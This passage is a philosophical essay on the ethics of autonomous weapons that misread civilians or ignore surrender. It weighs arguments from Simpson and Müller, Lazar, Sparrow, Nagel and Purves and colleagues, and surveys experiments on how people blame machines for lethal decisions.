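His argument seems right about the four civilians, though it doesn't settle how much extra risk soldiers must accept. A rule that they must accept any risk, however great, to avoid harming civilians would make most wars impossible to fight. McMahan points out in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* that war inevitably kills people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.

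### Who carries the risk and who benefits

Simpson and Müller offer a way to decide how many mistakes are tolerable without simply adding up deaths. They start with a population of 20 million and several policies for reducing a danger, the first two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
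| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had acted. Those people could reasonably refuse it. G protects half the population completely and the rest less fully, but everyone is better off than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

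Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble policy G, because the attacker's soldiers escape the risk entirely and enemy civilians face less risk than they would from a human army. The weapons must endanger civilians less than human forces would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. A weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 fighters could meet both conditions, and then nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Civilians get something in return for the risk, much as villagers below a new dam accept a small chance that it will burst because it protects them from floods.

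This is a better test than counting lives, but an average can hide a case of policy F. Suppose soldiers in a town would mistakenly kill ten of its 1,000 civilians, with everyone equally at risk. Drones would kill six, but all six would be among the 100 people who run while carrying something long. The average risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but the risk to those 100 people would rise from 1 per cent to 6 per cent, and they could fairly refuse the use of drones. Since Simpson and Müller want precautions that an army can justify to each person, their first condition should apply separately to every group that the software tends to misread.

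It should also apply to fighters who surrender. Simpson and Müller assume for simplicity that fighters have no complaint about being killed, but this isn't true once they surrender. A weapon could be safer for civilians than soldiers are, but far more dangerous for fighters who are trying to surrender.

The number of attacks also matters. Sparrow worries that weapons which keep soldiers out of danger will make war more likely. If a drone halves the risk to civilians in each attack, but its owner attacks three times as often, civilians face one and a half times the original risk.

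### How likely the victim was to be innocent

In a second version of Lazar's demolition story, Allie hears a voice in the building. It could be a television, but there is an 80 per cent chance that someone is inside. She goes ahead and kills Bruce. Lazar thinks this killing is a graver wrong than the first, because killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the act would kill one. Most people would say that Allie is more to blame than before but has done the same thing to Bruce.

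His first reason is disrespect. By going ahead at an 80 per cent risk of killing Bruce, Allie values avoiding his death at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition (1 ÷ 0.8). At a 1 per cent risk, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. His second reason is security. A person is secure only if others would refrain from killing him across a range of circumstances. Allie has shown that she would go ahead at any risk up to 80 per cent, so Bruce's survival would have depended on luck.

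Suppose two soldiers each shoot dead a man who turns out to be a shopkeeper. One had good evidence and was 95 per cent sure that the man was a fighter. The other shot a runner in the quiet street, knowing there was only a 17 per cent chance that he was a fighter. On Lazar's view the second killing is much worse, although both victims were equally innocent. The point about security applies especially well to autonomous weapons, because an army that sets a weapon to fire at 70 per cent confidence has decided in advance to kill everyone who scores above that, including the civilians among them.

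Lazar (2015) uses the same principle to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Almost all civilians are innocent, so whoever kills them usually takes a greater risk of killing an innocent person.

The principle offers less protection to civilians who look like fighters, because Lazar counts the probability that the killer sincerely believes. If a screen shows a 95 per cent chance that the shopkeeper is a fighter and the reviewer trusts it, killing him is a lesser wrong than if the screen had shown 50, even when 50 is the true figure. Lazar can still condemn an engineer who knew the number was wrong and left it on the screen. But the shopkeeper's complaint should not be weaker because his killers' software overstated the probability, so the gravity of the wrong can't depend only on the risk the attacker took.

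### Respect for the person

Some critics would object even to a machine that made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, the UN expert, argued that a machine deciding whom to kill treats people as mere targets, whereas a human might see a reason to spare them. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing is arbitrary unless a person deliberates about it, so nobody may delegate the decision to an automatic process.

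Sparrow examines this intuition using an essay on war by Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even an enemy is a person, and that whatever one does to him intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier can meet this requirement when killing an enemy by treating him as someone who is fighting and would be safe if he stopped. When a machine selects the victim, nobody seems to have thought about him.

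But Sparrow points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If she can have the right attitude to her victims, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. He therefore appeals to convention instead. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because people everywhere understand it as contempt for the dead. He thinks most people see killing by robot the same way, and that this is enough to support a ban, though he admits that the case for one has weaker foundations than critics have claimed.

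An argument from convention holds only while the convention lasts. People once found killing from the air shocking, for example. If people now recoil from killing by robots mainly because they expect robots to make mistakes, robots that made fewer mistakes would remove the objection.

Nagel's idea has more force when someone surrenders. Unlike a man being shelled in a trench, a man who raises his hands is addressing his enemy and asking for a response. If nobody is watching and the software has no category for the gesture, his enemy has set up the attack so that he can't get one. This disrespects him in a way that firing a cruise missile at a barracks doesn't disrespect the soldiers inside.

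### Killed for running

Suppose a drone kills one shopkeeper because he ran from a shell and another because he stood still holding a broom. Both were innocent and had the same right to live, so the second killing does not seem a lesser wrong than the first. People may still naturally find the first worse, because the man's attempt to stay alive got him killed.

The fact that a victim ran also doesn't make killing him worse in the way that using him would. Lazar's book *Sparing Civilians* distinguishes eliminative killing, which removes a supposed threat, from opportunistic killing, in which the killer benefits from the victim's presence. Bombing families to make their men surrender is opportunistic, and most philosophers who accept the distinction think opportunistic killing is worse. An attacker who mistakes a runner for a fighter gains nothing from his presence. The pilots who chased civilians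 at Kherson could not claim to have made that mistake, and if they meant to terrorise the city, they were also using their victims.

Running does change the character of the policy. The laws of war protect civilians from attack as long as they stay out of the fighting. A weapon that counts running as evidence against a person adds a condition that he can't safely meet, because standing still under shellfire may kill him too. The side that fired the shell may also have launched the drone, in which case it frightened him into running and then counted his running as evidence against him.

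People can learn to avoid a predictable error, which is one advantage it has over a random one. In a street with a drone overhead and no shelling, someone who knows that the drone attacks runners can walk. But visitors, children and anyone in a panic won't know to walk or won't manage to. The book also argues that killing civilians is worse because they are vulnerable and defenceless, and running people who can neither fight back nor explain themselves are a clear case.

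### Killed after giving up

A fighter who surrenders accepts a danger he could have avoided. He gives up the rifle and trench that let him defend himself, because his enemy claims to accept a rule that protects fighters who surrender.

This gives the surrendering soldier a claim that the shopkeeper doesn't have, like that of someone who hands over money because of a promise. If a state has joined the treaties, teaches its own troops to surrender by raising their hands and then sends weapons that can't recognise raised hands, it has invited him to disarm and failed to do its part. That makes killing him a graver wrong, even if nobody saw him. A rare error by a weapon that usually spares people who surrender is less of a betrayal, because no reasonable soldier thinks surrender is perfectly safe.

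If an army's drones ignore surrender, announcing this would not make the policy acceptable. It would avoid the betrayal, because nobody would then disarm in front of a drone expecting to be spared. But the announcement would come close to a threat to leave no survivors, which Article 40 forbids.

None of this makes killing the surrendering fighter clearly worse than killing the shopkeeper. The fighter took up arms and may have killed people an hour earlier. The shopkeeper never gave anyone a reason to attack him, and his right to live doesn't depend on making a gesture of surrender.

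The greater harm is to other soldiers. Suppose a soldier thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if he fights on. If 95 per cent of surrenders succeed, he should surrender, so a 5 per cent failure rate doesn't by itself stop soldiers surrendering. But suppose half the drones over his trench have pilots who honour 95 per cent of surrenders, and the other half are autonomous and attack everyone who surrenders. He can't tell which kind he is facing, since they may look the same. His chance of surviving a surrender is then 47.5 per cent, so he should fight on, even if the next drone has a pilot who would have spared him.

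In the earlier example, autonomous weapons killed ten of the 200 people who tried to surrender. If all 200 instead fought on because they no longer trusted surrender, and each had a 60 per cent chance of survival, 80 would die, along with any of the attacker's soldiers they killed. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a strong reason to insist that autonomous weapons spare people who surrender. Soldiers judge the odds from rumours and videos, and one widely shared film of a drone killing a man with his hands up could deter more of them from surrendering than the true error rate would.

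### Whether it matters that a machine chose

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine can't kill for the right reasons, however good its decisions are. In their view, something is wrong with sending a racist to war if he joined the army to kill people of another race, even if he shoots only lawful targets. The same is true of a sociopath who follows every rule of war without caring about anyone's life. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, since it can detect a surrender without understanding why that matters. They think this counts against using such weapons, though saving enough lives could outweigh it.

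A bomb, like an autonomous weapon, has no reasons for killing, and nobody thinks that makes bombing worse than shooting. Purves and his colleagues can answer that a person chooses the bomb's victims and can have good reasons for doing so. But a bomb dropped on a headquarters can kill eight civilians whom nobody chose, and a mine kills people whom nobody had in mind. If the reasons of the person who planted the mine are enough, it is hard to see why those of a commander who launches an autonomous drone are not.

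*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons are preferable to soldiers who might, because real soldiers will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. It also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express the reasons of its human commanders. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) likewise concludes that the original argument is unsound.

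Jenkins and Purves have since made a different argument with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why death by machine should be worse than death by a soldier. They suggest that soldiers enter a kind of contract, in which each gives up only the right not to be attacked by other human beings. In their view, a robot can't understand the value of a life, so a soldier can't give it his permission to kill, and a commander who sends one breaks the contract.

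This argument adds little in these cases, whatever its merits for ordinary fighting. The shopkeeper never gave anyone, human or machine, the right to kill him, and the surrendering man did but has taken it back. A soldier who shot either of them would therefore wrong him too. The right-reasons argument has a similar limitation, because it concerns weapons that choose their targets correctly, and there was no good reason to kill these people.

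Leaving the choice to a machine can still make things worse indirectly. A pilot who misread a man might notice his face at the last moment and turn away, but a simple classifier would not. That lost chance of survival matters, but an army could in principle measure it against the chances that a machine would add because it does not panic.

### How people judge killer machines

If respect partly depends on convention, as Sparrow thinks, then what ordinary people believe about these killings is evidence about how wrong they are. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, ran three experiments, the first with 633 participants. People read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners aboard. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing.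 They blamed the robot more for doing nothing, but only when pictures showed it as mechanical-looking. They judged a humanoid robot much as they judged the man.

The difference disappears when an artist redraws the robot, so it is poor evidence of a deep moral truth about machines. It also conflicts with the idea that people always want machines to refrain from killing.

*AI in the Sky* (2019) studied how people judge a military decision made by an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot. Each had to choose whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel and risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51 per cent the drone. Among those who were, more than 80 per cent said the machine should launch, and they said the same of the pilot. They distributed blame differently, apparently because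 they assumed each had a different place in the chain of command. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviews this research and finds that people tend to hold humans and machines to the same norms.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants for *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Participants approved less when an AI withdrew life support than when a human doctor did, even if the AI only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the decision was to continue treatment or involved active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain its decisions accounted for part of the difference.

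Those doubts suggest that some of the disapproval would fade if people came to trust the machines. The military results are also a problem for Sparrow's argument, because respondents who would let an AI launch a missile near a child don't seem to regard killing by machine as an insult to humanity. But they were judging a strike on a terrorist compound, and none of these experiments included a person trying to surrender.
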